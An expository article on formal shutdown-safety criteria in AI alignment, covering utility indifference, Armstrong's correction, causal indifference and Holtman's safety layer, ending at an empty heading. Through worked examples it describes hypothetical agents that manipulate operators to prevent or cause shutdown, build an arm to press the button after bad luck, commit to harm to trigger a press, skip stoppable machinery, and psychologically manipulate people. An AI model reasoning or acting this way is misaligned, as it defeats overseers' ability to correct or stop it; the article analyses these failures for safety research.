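# Formal alignment criteria that are met while the intended safety property fails

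## What a formal criterion for a safety property is, and how it can miss

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, often start with a safety property that they can describe in words but not in mathematics. For example, they may want a system that people can switch off, or one that does not wreck its surroundings while it works. They can't prove theorems about a property stated this way, so they write down a more exact condition and prove that some design satisfies it. The exact condition is the *formal criterion*, and the safety property it stands in for is the *intended property*. A design can meet the formal criterion without having the intended property, and this has happened repeatedly in research on AI shutdown.

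Password rules are an everyday example. Website owners want passwords that attackers cannot guess. Software has no simple test for "hard to guess", so many sites adopted composition rules, which require a mix of character types. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains its password guidance, describes how people responded. A user who would have picked "password" is likely to pick "Password1" if the site requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers try such passwords because they have worked before.

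The case has four steps, and the failed proposals in shutdown research go through the same four:

1. A concern in words: attackers should not be able to guess a user's password.
2. A formal criterion: the password contains a capital letter, a digit and a symbol.
3. A proof that a design meets the criterion: the sign-up form rejects every string that lacks one of these, so every password on the site has all of them.
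4. A counterexample, in which the criterion holds and the concern comes true anyway: "Password1!".

People usually respond by repairing the criterion. NIST recommends longer passwords and a blocklist of common or previously breached ones, which rules out "Password1!". But it also notes that phishing and keystroke logging work equally well on strong and weak passwords. If the owner wanted to keep strangers out of the accounts, no condition on a password's characters could have ensured that. A criterion can therefore fail to exclude bad cases of the thing it tests, such as weak passwords, or it can test only part of what the safety property requires. A criterion with either flaw can still have some value. NIST found that composition rules help somewhat, though less than people first thought, and that they severely reduce usability.

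### Expected utility and incentives

Most formal work on shutdown models an AI system as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, which is the action *a* that maximises Σ p(o | a) · U(a, o), where *o* runs over the outcomes. Saying that such an agent "prefers" one option to another means that the first has higher expected utility.

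*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the consequences with casino gambles. Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads and $10 on tails, an expected value of $55. The casino offers to reduce the large prize to $90 but raise the chance of winning it to 75 per cent, which brings the expected value to $70. A gambler who cares only about expected money accepts, in effect giving up $10 of the prize to shift the odds. If both sides of the coin paid $100, shifting the odds would gain the gambler nothing. Raising the chance of one side to 75 per cent while cutting the other side's prize to $90 would lower the expected value from $100 to $97.50.

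An agent with a shutdown button can face the same calculation as the gambler with the coin. The agent gets 100 units of utility if it continues its task and 10 if someone presses the button, and it thinks a press is as likely as not. Talking its operators out of pressing would take effort, which would lower the task's value to 90 units, but it would also lower the chance of a press to a quarter. This raises the agent's expected utility from 55 to 70, so it tries to persuade them. If it valued shutdown more than continuing, the same reasoning would lead it to spend effort on getting the button pressed. It has no incentive to spend effort changing the odds only when both outcomes have equal value. Utility indifference is a design based on this idea, and it adds enough utility to shutdown to make the two outcomes equal.

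Persuading the operators is not part of this agent's utility function. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the word *incentives* for secondary objectives like this, which a goal and an environment together induce. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define one kind exactly. Suppose the agent could choose its effect on a variable separately from its decision's other effects. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable if this choice would make a difference to its expected utility under every optimal policy.

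Everitt and colleagues need only a diagram of causes and effects to test where an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable as a means to utility. There must be a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the variable and from the variable to utility. For example, a recommender system that earns reward for clicks shows posts that change a user's opinions, and those opinions change what the user clicks on. The path exists, so the system may gain by making its users more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts. The posts may still change people's opinions as a side effect, because the definition of the incentive covers only influence that serves as a means to utility.

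### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can nearly always score higher on its utility function if it keeps operating.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. For any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay for good makes staying on best. If there are many such states, each assignment that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour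 avoiding it. "Most goals" here means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. In Pac-Man, for instance, a fatal move leads to one "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of possible endings within reach. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore avoids dying under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

The theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite environments, but trained systems are seldom optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to goals that an agent might learn. It shows that a fraction n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with the agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where *n* is the number of states whose rewards can be swapped with the shutdown state's. This result also depends on simplifying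 assumptions.

One of them has been heavily criticized. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the result matters only if training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, as though good behaviour in familiar situations taught an agent nothing about unfamiliar ones. Someone who has learned not to steal, for example, does not need a separate lesson about stealing unattended albino snakes. He makes a related point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with the agent's goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank because he cares about other things as well. Turner and colleagues concede part of this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one blindly.

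These objections count against the forecast that advanced AI systems will probably resist being switched off. But an agent that expects more utility from continuing to run still gains by making it less likely that the shutdown button is pressed. A designer who wants a guarantee has to deal with that incentive even if it turns out to be rare.

### Corrigibility and the five desiderata

Soares and colleagues called the property they wanted *corrigibility*. Informally, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and it meets four requirements. (1) It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. (2) It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. (3) It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. (4) It must preserve the programmers' ability to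 correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds must also be corrigible.

That is a great deal to formalise at once, so they cut it down to the *shutdown problem*. In their model the agent takes one action, then the programmers press a button or leave it alone, then the agent takes a second action. Two utility functions are already on the table. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets at least these five desiderata:

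1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give the agent an incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U must give the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
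5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) still uses the list, almost unchanged, as the standard its own design has to meet.

The list already leaves out parts of the definition. It covers deception only where it bears on the button, and it omits the duty to repair broken safety equipment. The desiderata are also still stated in words, and some are hard to make precise. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors obedient (desideratum 4) when all of that effort takes away from its pursuit of U_N (desideratum 5). An agent required to do whatever it takes might use up resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Even U_S is a placeholder, since an agent halfway through putting up a building should perhaps not let go of the heavy machinery the moment someone presses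 the button.

Researchers work with definitions they themselves call incomplete mostly because nobody has a complete one. Soares and colleagues would ideally like an agent that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but they say they are not close to formalising that. They are also sceptical of listing bad behaviours and penalising each one. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers but is penalised for "deception" has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They study shutdown because, although it is a crude form of correction, it is simple enough to model and brings out the same conflict of incentives. They do not expect anyone to use their shutdown button on a real machine.

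A partial definition also makes assumptions explicit, so critics know which ones to challenge. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a safety theorem for an AI whose objective is to reach and press a shutdown button outside an inner sandbox. The proof would need strong assumptions, including that the AI's capabilities do not make large sudden jumps, so that it breaks out and presses the button before it becomes dangerous. The proof would also have to account for people who push ahead regardless after such a shutdown.

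### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart put the idea forward in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The law fits password composition rules fairly well. It fits less obviously when a definition left out part of the concern from the start.

A proof can also be false. On the password site, the equivalent would be a bug in the sign-up form that accepts "password" despite the rule. In the literature on incentives, Nielsen and Jensen tried in 1999 to prove which observations are useful to a decision-maker. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's argument shows only that utility depends statistically on a given observation. It does not follow that the observation changes the *expected* utility, which is what matters to the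 decision. The remedy for a false proof is a better one, which Everitt and colleagues supplied along with a corrected criterion.

A password form can enforce its rules correctly and still accept a weak password such as "Password1!". Checking the code again won't help, because the fault is in the rules. Utility indifference failed in the same way. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this design will not sacrifice any utility, as measured by its normal utility function U_N, merely to change the probability that its shutdown button will be pressed. The proof is sound, but later in the same paper they describe an agent that fits the theorem and still arranges for its own button to be pressed whenever it has bad luck.

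Nayebi shows that even an agent that meets the desiderata themselves can lack the intended safety property. He models a single exchange in which an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide, and each may see only part of the situation. Some policies in this model satisfy desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 and still leave the human worse off in expectation. Desideratum 4 does not arise because the assistant has no time to build anything. This harm is possible because the desiderata require the assistant to respond to the human's decision, and the human may let a harmful action go ahead. To prove that his own design benefits the human, Nayebi has to add assumptions that are not on the list, chiefly that the human switches the assistant off whenever that is the better option in expectation.

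## Utility indifference and the incentive to press the button

An obvious way to build an agent that works until its operators stop it is to give it a task utility U_N that applies if nobody presses the shutdown button and a shutdown utility U_S that applies if somebody does. Soares and colleagues begin with this combination. In their simplest case, U_S takes two values, high if the agent shuts down after a press and low if it carries on.

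The agent obeys a button press as long as the high payoff exceeds the low one. But the size of the high payoff also determines whether the agent prefers a press to no press, and the agent can act on that preference before anyone presses the button.

### When shutdown pays too little or too much

The agent in the earlier example can talk its operators out of pressing the button. Doing so cuts the task's value from 100 units to 90 and the chance of a press from a half to a quarter. If the shutdown payoff is *c*, leaving the operators alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *c*, and persuading them has an expected value of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × *c*. Persuasion has the higher expected value whenever *c* is below 70.

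Soares and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1. If an action lowers expected U_N and makes a press less likely, the agent will take it whenever the shutdown payoff is below some threshold. Theorem 2 shows that if the payoff is high enough, the agent will give up some expected U_N to make a press *more* likely. If *c* were above 110, our agent would give up the same 10 units to raise the chance of a press to three quarters. This second error may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button but stands to gain a lot from a press might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

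In this example, any shutdown payoff between 70 and 110 avoids both problems. If manipulating the operators lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 unit, the safe range shrinks to between 97 and 101. The less the agent loses by influencing the operators, the more closely the two payoffs have to match. Soares and colleagues therefore set the shutdown payoff equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

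A fixed shutdown payoff soon stops matching what the agent expects to gain by continuing to run. If the agent wins a lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown and a reason to prevent it. If it suffers a setback, shutdown becomes more attractive. The payoff has to change with the agent's prospects, which the programmers can't work out in advance.

### Armstrong's correction

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed a payoff that moves in this way. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. A capable system would see the danger and take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted a system that would have no reason to do so. Making destruction worth exactly as much to the system as a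 successful rebellion would require calculating the value of rebellion, and anyone who could do that would simply make it very low. He therefore needed a method that works on a utility function too complicated for its designers to follow.

His solution places a random event X between the button and the explosives. X nearly always lets the signal through (X = 1) and very occasionally blocks it (X = 0). He sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Each group E contains some worlds where the signal gets through, E₁, and some where it does not, E₀. The worlds in E₀ keep their original utility *u*. Each world *w* in E₁ gets a new one:

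v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the probability-weighted average utilities of the two sets. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expected if the explosives went off and adds the utility it expected if they didn't. The average of *v* over E₁ then equals its average over E₀, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on how likely the explosion is.

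An exchange under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the forum post that set out the idea, shows why sorting by history matters. Suppose the agent may or may not have a backup copy and loses utility from destruction only if it has none. Destruction without a backup is worth 0, and every other combination is worth 2. A single correction for all the worlds where the agent is destroyed would add 1 to each, bringing their average to 2, like the rest. But if the agent then learns that it has no backup, destruction is worth 1 and survival 2, so it has an incentive to protect itself again. Armstrong's formula avoids this because it calculates a separate correction for each history, and whether a backup exists is already part of the history.

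The same post gives a small example of how indifference might help a designer. An AI system that rebels without first dealing with the observer has a 1 per cent chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. Taking control of the observer first raises the chance of failure to 2 per cent, because that extra step could go wrong. An indifferent system skips the step, so the observer keeps a working detonator. One commenter doubted that this would help much, because the observer might have other ways to stop the system, and the system would still have reason to look cooperative until it could defeat them all. Armstrong replied that the difference might be small, "but maybe some".

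Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, apply the correction to the press itself instead of to a random event behind it. They leave U_N as it is when nobody presses and add a term *f* to U_S when somebody does. If a₁ is the agent's first action, taken before any press, the combined utility function is:

- U = U_N if there is no press
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

They want both cases to have the same expected utility, whatever the agent does first:

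E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁]

Since f(a₁) depends only on the first action, it is a constant inside the right-hand expectation and can come out of it. Rearranging gives the correction:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term is a bonus that pays the agent for everything it would have expected to achieve without a press, so it has nothing to gain from preventing one. The second is a penalty that takes away whatever it expects to earn under U_S, so it has nothing to gain from causing one. (An agent that acts many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.)

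After a press, the correction *f* adds the same constant to the value of every second action, so it does not change which one is best. The agent therefore picks the second action that U_S alone would recommend, and *f* is calculated using that action. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though *f* depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains *f*.

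### What the proofs establish

Theorem 3 follows directly: an agent that sees a press behaves like an agent that maximises U_S, and so it shuts down.

Theorem 4 concerns the agent's first action, a₁, which it takes before any press. After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press; a₁] plus the correction. The U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press; a₁], which is also its expected utility if nobody presses. Its overall expected utility therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press, and the agent chooses the first action with the highest value of E[U_N | no press; a₁]. In the running example, leaving the operators alone is now worth 100 and persuading them is worth 90, so the agent leaves them alone. It would not accept even a small loss of utility to change the probability of a press.

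By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. The agent may accurately predict that someone will press it, but the correction makes this prediction irrelevant to its choice.

Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* why he preferred changing the agent's values to planting the false belief. It is hard to define "the button will never be pressed" in basic terms, and giving factually wrong beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable results. An agent with the corrected values at least has an accurate picture of the world, but it can still behave as oddly as if it held the false belief. Armstrong proves an instance of this after extending the correction from shutdown to any change of goals, from a utility function *u* to another, *v*. Suppose an agent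 can add 5 units to *u* today or 6 units next week, and it knows that its goals will change tomorrow. It waits for the 6 units, but by next week it no longer cares about *u*, so it never does the job.

Armstrong calls an agent's willingness to sacrifice future values for a tiny present gain "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but he grants that the behaviour may be undesirable. An agent that planned sensibly for the change would have to give it some weight in its decisions, which the correction is designed to prevent.

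### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show that Theorem 4 covers neither desideratum 2 nor desideratum 3, though it appears to cover both. These desiderata require that the agent have no incentive to prevent or cause a button press.

The counterexample uses one fair coin. Under U_N, the agent gets 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can either watch or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, the agent values each action at its expected U_N *given that the button is not pressed*.

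- **Watching.** The coin has no influence on the button, so if there is no press the chance of heads is still one half. The value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- **Building the arm.** The button now stays up only if the coin lands heads, so if there is no press the chance of heads is 1. The value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. But the correction then gives the agent the utility it would have expected had there been no press. That is 10 units, because with the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

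The proof of Theorem 4 is correct. Under the theorem, the agent never chooses an action with a lower value of E[U_N | no press; a₁], and building the arm has the higher value. The manipulative actions in Theorems 1 and 2 all lower this quantity, so the corrected agent avoids them. The arm raises it by tying the press to bad luck. Even if the parts used up 4 units of value, building the arm would still be worth 6, against 5 for watching. So "pays no cost to change the chance of a press" is true only if cost means a loss in expected U_N across the cases without a press. The programmers were concerned that the agent might cause a press at all, which the formal criterion does not rule out.

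By the same arithmetic, the agent interferes with presses that follow good luck. If someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, no press means tails, and the agent's expected utility is 0. Removing the arm brings it back to 5. In a realistic setting, the programmers could have the same effect as the arm. They do not fully trust U_N, so they might well shut the agent down when it receives news that is extremely good according to U_N. The agent then has an incentive to change the programmers so that they stop doing this.

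The agent may take a gamble even if the good outcome is very unlikely. Suppose it can choose between a safe job worth 100 units and a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability one in a million. If it can arrange for the button to be pressed after every losing result, it values the gamble at 1,000 and takes it. It will then almost certainly lose and shut down.

An agent that cannot reach its button can get humans to press it instead. Soares and colleagues point out that it may commit itself in advance to destructive acts whenever its results are disappointing, so that humans see the destruction and press the button. If they do so reliably, the destruction does not lower the agent's expected utility, because it happens only in cases with a press, where U_N does not count and the correction offsets any loss in U_S. The agent would then behave harmfully to get the programmers to press a button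 they intended for stopping harmful behaviour.

The philosopher David Lewis criticized this kind of reasoning in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect to be true on learning that it had taken that action. He accused the theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Building the arm ensures that the agent is no longer running when the news is bad, but it doesn't make heads any more likely.

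*Utility indifference*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes the same behaviour in an agent with a different formula. This agent gives a fixed weight of, say, 75 per cent to U_N given no press and 25 per cent to U_S given a press, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and an impact would be very bad under U_N, the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid hits. It then acts as though this commitment had cut the chance of an impact to 25 per cent. Both formulas evaluate U_N only in cases without a press, and the agent can influence which cases those are.

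Armstrong's original version blocks the manoeuvre by having a random event, X, determine whether the signal gets through after the button is pressed. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* proposed a lottery version of the manoeuvre, in which the agent buys a ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Armstrong answered, and the commenter agreed, that the agent has already lost the lottery by the time X happens. The correction therefore compares an agent that lost and blew up with one that lost and survived, and neither has any winnings. This defence requires that the agent cannot influence X, which is one advantage of using a quantum measurement. Armstrong's version also makes the agent act as though the signal will always fail to get through. Such an agent would bet everything it owns on a blocked signal, at almost any odds, and Soares and colleagues list bad gambles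 of this sort as the version's remaining defect.

Researchers disagree about whether it is always wrong for an agent to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement from his statement of the shutdown problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request. That reasoning does not justify building the arm, because the agent builds it only in case a coin toss goes badly under U_N, and pressing the button protects no one.

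### Machinery that ignores the button

The second failure does not depend on luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent at the start of a construction project that has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, but this would take slightly more time or computing power.

Say the careful software reduces the value of the project from 100 units to 99, and U_S imposes a penalty of a million units if the machines keep moving after a press. The corrections work out as follows:

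| | Careful software | Cheap software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| Expected U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f(a₁) | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the cheap software, even if someone is almost certain to press the button. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent takes an action that is better under U_N, however slightly, even if it is far worse under U_S. Raising the penalty to a billion would not change the choice, because the correction would rise with it.

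The heavy machinery stands for anything the agent builds or becomes. As it acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code, it will not accept any inconvenience to keep itself capable of shutting down. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent also has no motive to protect the button and may take it apart for raw materials. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reaches a similar result with a simple version of indifference, in which the agent receives its compensation on reaching a state where it is about to shut down. The agent lets the shutdown happen if avoiding that state would slightly reduce its utility, but avoids the shutdown if it can gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else.

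Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version escapes this failure, but Armstrong is less confident. The main open problems he lists for the indifference approach in his 2015 paper include unprotected machinery for changing the agent's values and subagents built without such machinery. He thinks a small change to the framework may resolve these two problems.

Arbital reports a related flaw in a formula it attributes to Armstrong's 2010 report. In that formula, the offset is the best expected utility the agent could achieve under U_N minus the best it could achieve under U_S. The article credits the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two co-authors of *Corrigibility*, and sums it up as the warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." An agent that makes a series of decisions runs into one of two problems, depending on how it treats the offset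 as circumstances change.

An agent may use today's offset even though its future self will use a different one. Suppose the best it can do is 100 under U_N and 10 under U_S, so the offset is 90. If a setback then halves the best it can do under U_N to 50, its future self would recalculate the offset as 40 and be indifferent again. Today's agent, using 90, values a press after the setback at 100 and continued work at 50. It therefore has a reason to stop its future self from recalculating, and might do so if it can modify itself. Arbital calls this conflict dynamic inconsistency.

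In the other case, the designers build the recalculation into the utility function from the start. The agent's preferences are then consistent over time, but anything that damages its prospects under U_S increases the offset by the same amount. The agent therefore behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function and does nothing to maintain its shutdown function. The same cancellation occurs in Theorem 6, because *f* also contains U_S with a minus sign. The 2010 report uses a single utility function, and averages where Arbital's formula has best achievable values, but it subtracts U(E₁) in the same way. An agent that follows it has equally little reason to care what happens in the worlds where the explosives go off.

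One could try to keep the correction and rule out the damage by assumption. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference gives obedient behaviour that benefits the user under certain conditions. One is that the agent can still obey after a press no matter what it did before, and that the human can also stop any subagents. Another is that caution does not reduce the agent's utility. Neither condition holds in the heavy machinery example, because the agent's first action decides whether the machines can stop, and caution reduces its utility by 1 unit. The proof identifies environments in which indifference would be safe, but it gives the agent no reason to keep its environment that way.

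Theorem 6 also sharpens the conflict between desideratum 4, on obedient successors, and desideratum 5, on maximising U_N "otherwise". If "otherwise" covers everything the agent does before a press, the agent should choose the cheap software, and giving up even 1 unit of U_N for careful software violates desideratum 5. Somebody therefore has to decide how much U_N a working shutdown function is worth, because neither the desiderata nor the correction specifies an amount.

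### Penalties and the toaster

A designer might respond to these failures by penalizing arms that press buttons and machinery that ignores them. The penalty would have to be in U_N, because the correction cancels any penalty in U_S. A large enough penalty in U_N would lead the agent to write the careful software.

Soares and colleagues object to this whole approach, as they do to penalising "deception", because the agent keeps its incentive and searches for methods that the penalties miss. They compare the design to a toaster that burns bread, which an engineer should not fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They regard the agent's search as a fault even if it finds nothing, because programmers should not write code that looks for ways to harm them, however unlikely they think it is to succeed. They want a design in which the incentive never arises.

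The coin example gives this argument some support. A penalty for building mechanical arms would not reduce the agent's incentive to get the button pressed after bad luck, and the agent could still get it pressed by committing to destructive acts. The argument is weaker against a penalty for machinery that ignores the button. The agent picks that software to save 1 unit, not to escape shutdown, so a modest penalty would change its choice in that case, though the designers would still need a definition of disobedient machinery that covered everything the agent might build. Armstrong, who co-wrote the toaster comparison, wrote in his own paper of the same year that indifference "must be combined with more active measures" if the button is to survive.

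Utility indifference is itself a compensating term, and it does remove the incentive it targets. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually about the button press instead of conditioning on its absence. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery problem, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is fairly central to how the correction works.

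## Removing the incentive to influence shutdown, and what remains

Soares and colleagues suggested reasoning counterfactually about the button, which means considering how well the agent would do if something kept the button from being pressed. Several later designs use this counterfactual or a similar one. They belong to a family of methods that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) define by its purpose in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*. Each method modifies an agent's reward so that the agent does not manipulate the probability of some event, such as its own shutdown, or so that it behaves as if the event were certain or impossible.

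### Setting the button from outside

*Causal indifference* replaces conditioning with an intervention. Someone who sees a wet pavement can infer that it has probably rained. Someone who wets the pavement with a hose learns nothing about the weather. Causal models write the second case as do(wet), which means that something outside the model sets the variable and leaves its causes as they were. A causally indifferent agent chooses the first action a₁ that maximises

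E[U_N | do(no press); a₁] + E[U_S | do(press); a₁]

Once it sees whether anyone has actually pressed the button, it follows U_S or U_N accordingly.

Intervening on the button removes the coin trick. With the arm in place, an unpressed button used to imply heads, which made building the arm worth 10 units. Under do(no press), the coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm pushes but the button stays up. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, or slightly less if the parts cost anything. The agent also has no reason to remove someone else's arm, because the intervention overrides that one too.

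The result also changes in the heavy machinery example. U_S now enters the sum with a plus sign, and no correction cancels it, so the careful software scores 99 + 0 = 99 and the cheap software scores 100 − 1,000,000 = −999,900. The agent therefore writes the careful software, and for the same reason it keeps any subagents it builds stoppable.

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt prove a general version. If the agent has at least one policy that obeys every shutdown request, then some finite penalty for failing to stop makes a causally indifferent agent obey them all. This condition is much weaker than the one in their result for utility indifference, which assumes that the agent remains able to obey.

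Designers still have to choose a penalty that outweighs the most the agent could gain by disobeying. The penalty applies only when the agent fails to stop, so deterring a policy that fails once in a thousand button presses takes a penalty about a thousand times larger than deterring one that always fails. A commenter called lackofcheese raised a version of this worry in 2014 under *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, a post by Nate Soares (So8res), just after the two had worked out an early form of the causal formula in the comments. An agent that decides it must take over the world to "save" it, for example, might build an army of subagents and judge that making them stoppable is not worth the added risk of failure. Lackofcheese thought that a well-designed U_S would penalise large failures more heavily than small ones. Soares agreed with the concern and replied that specifying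 U_S, and making it interact well with U_N, is really hard.

### Bets and bombs

In the same thread, Armstrong found a flaw in the formula. Suppose the operators are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 units back if nobody presses. The agent should refuse, since it will never receive the 2 units. But under do(no press) the deal is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts if the deal doesn't affect U_S.

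So8res tried to fix this problem by separating the signal the agent receives from the physical act of pressing the button. The intervention then changes only the signal. If the deal depends on whether people physically push the button, the agent refuses it, because in the world it imagines, they push the button and the signal fails to register. If the deal depends on the signal itself, the agent still accepts. So8res conceded, "Yep, it's blackmailable." The obvious fix was to make the agent act as though nobody else could observe the signal, which So8res called "horribly hacky".

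Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, makes the difficulty easier to see by replacing the intervention with hardware. A hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die:

- With a tiny probability ε, the mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does.
- With the same probability ε, it pushes the button down.
- Otherwise it does nothing, and people control the button as usual.

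The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility counts U_N in the first case and U_S in the second, with relative weights the designers choose, and ignores the third. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in the two cases that count, so the agent does neither. However, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which utility function it will follow.

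In almost every real situation, the die has no effect. The agent therefore plans for a world in which the button's position is unrelated to whether people want to press it, and it will accept bets that make sense only there.

Taylor's second problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If people try to press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs, which reduce U_N. The agent cares about exactly these cases, so it has a motive to keep people from using bombs, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. This motive does not involve the button. Telling people in advance not to use bombs would remove this motive, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

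A different repair keeps the connection between people's reasons and their choice. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* sorts possible worlds by which utility function people would choose for the agent if the agent did nothing. Where they would choose *u*, the agent evaluates its actions by *u*, and where they would choose *v*, by *v*. The weights are the probabilities of each choice under inaction:

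P(u | inaction) × E[u | a] + P(v | inaction) × E[v | a]

The agent can't raise its score by persuading people to choose *u*, because the weights depend only on what they would choose if it did nothing. The worlds in the second group are also the ones where people would have had reason to choose *v*, which the die does not guarantee.

### Holtman's safety layer and two relatives

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proposes a safety layer that designers can add to any utility-maximising agent by transforming its utility function. In the paper's running example, an agent controls a car factory and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones in each time step. An electric car always earns 1 point. A petrol car earns 2 points until the public decides against petrol and presses a button, and −2 after that. If the agent doesn't try to influence them, people press the button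 at the end of the sixth time step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

Ten petrol cars earn 20 points and ten electric cars earn 10, so before discounting, each time step of delay is worth 10 points, while a step of lobbying reduces the score by only 2. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbies for delay whenever it has any lobbying power. Raising the reward for each electric car built after the press to exactly 2 points stops the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The designers would have to build in this exact balance before starting the agent, because if people chose the figure at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about that too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea of having the agent calculate the balance itself when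 someone presses the button.

Holtman claims to prove that agents with the layer satisfy all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, and a sixth, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Unlike Armstrong's indifferent agent, these agents have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer anyway. Holtman also reports that a follow-up paper describes an agent that provably meets all these desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

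*Safe interruptibility*, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2016, is a variant of indifference for agents that make decisions in sequence. Holtman places it in research on learning agents, where it suppresses one kind of unwanted drift in what the agent learns. *Path-specific objectives*, from a 2022 paper by Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, generalise the causal approach by having designers choose a causal path along which the agent should not optimise. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as the special case in which that path runs from the agent's early actions to the shutdown instruction.

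### Influence without an incentive

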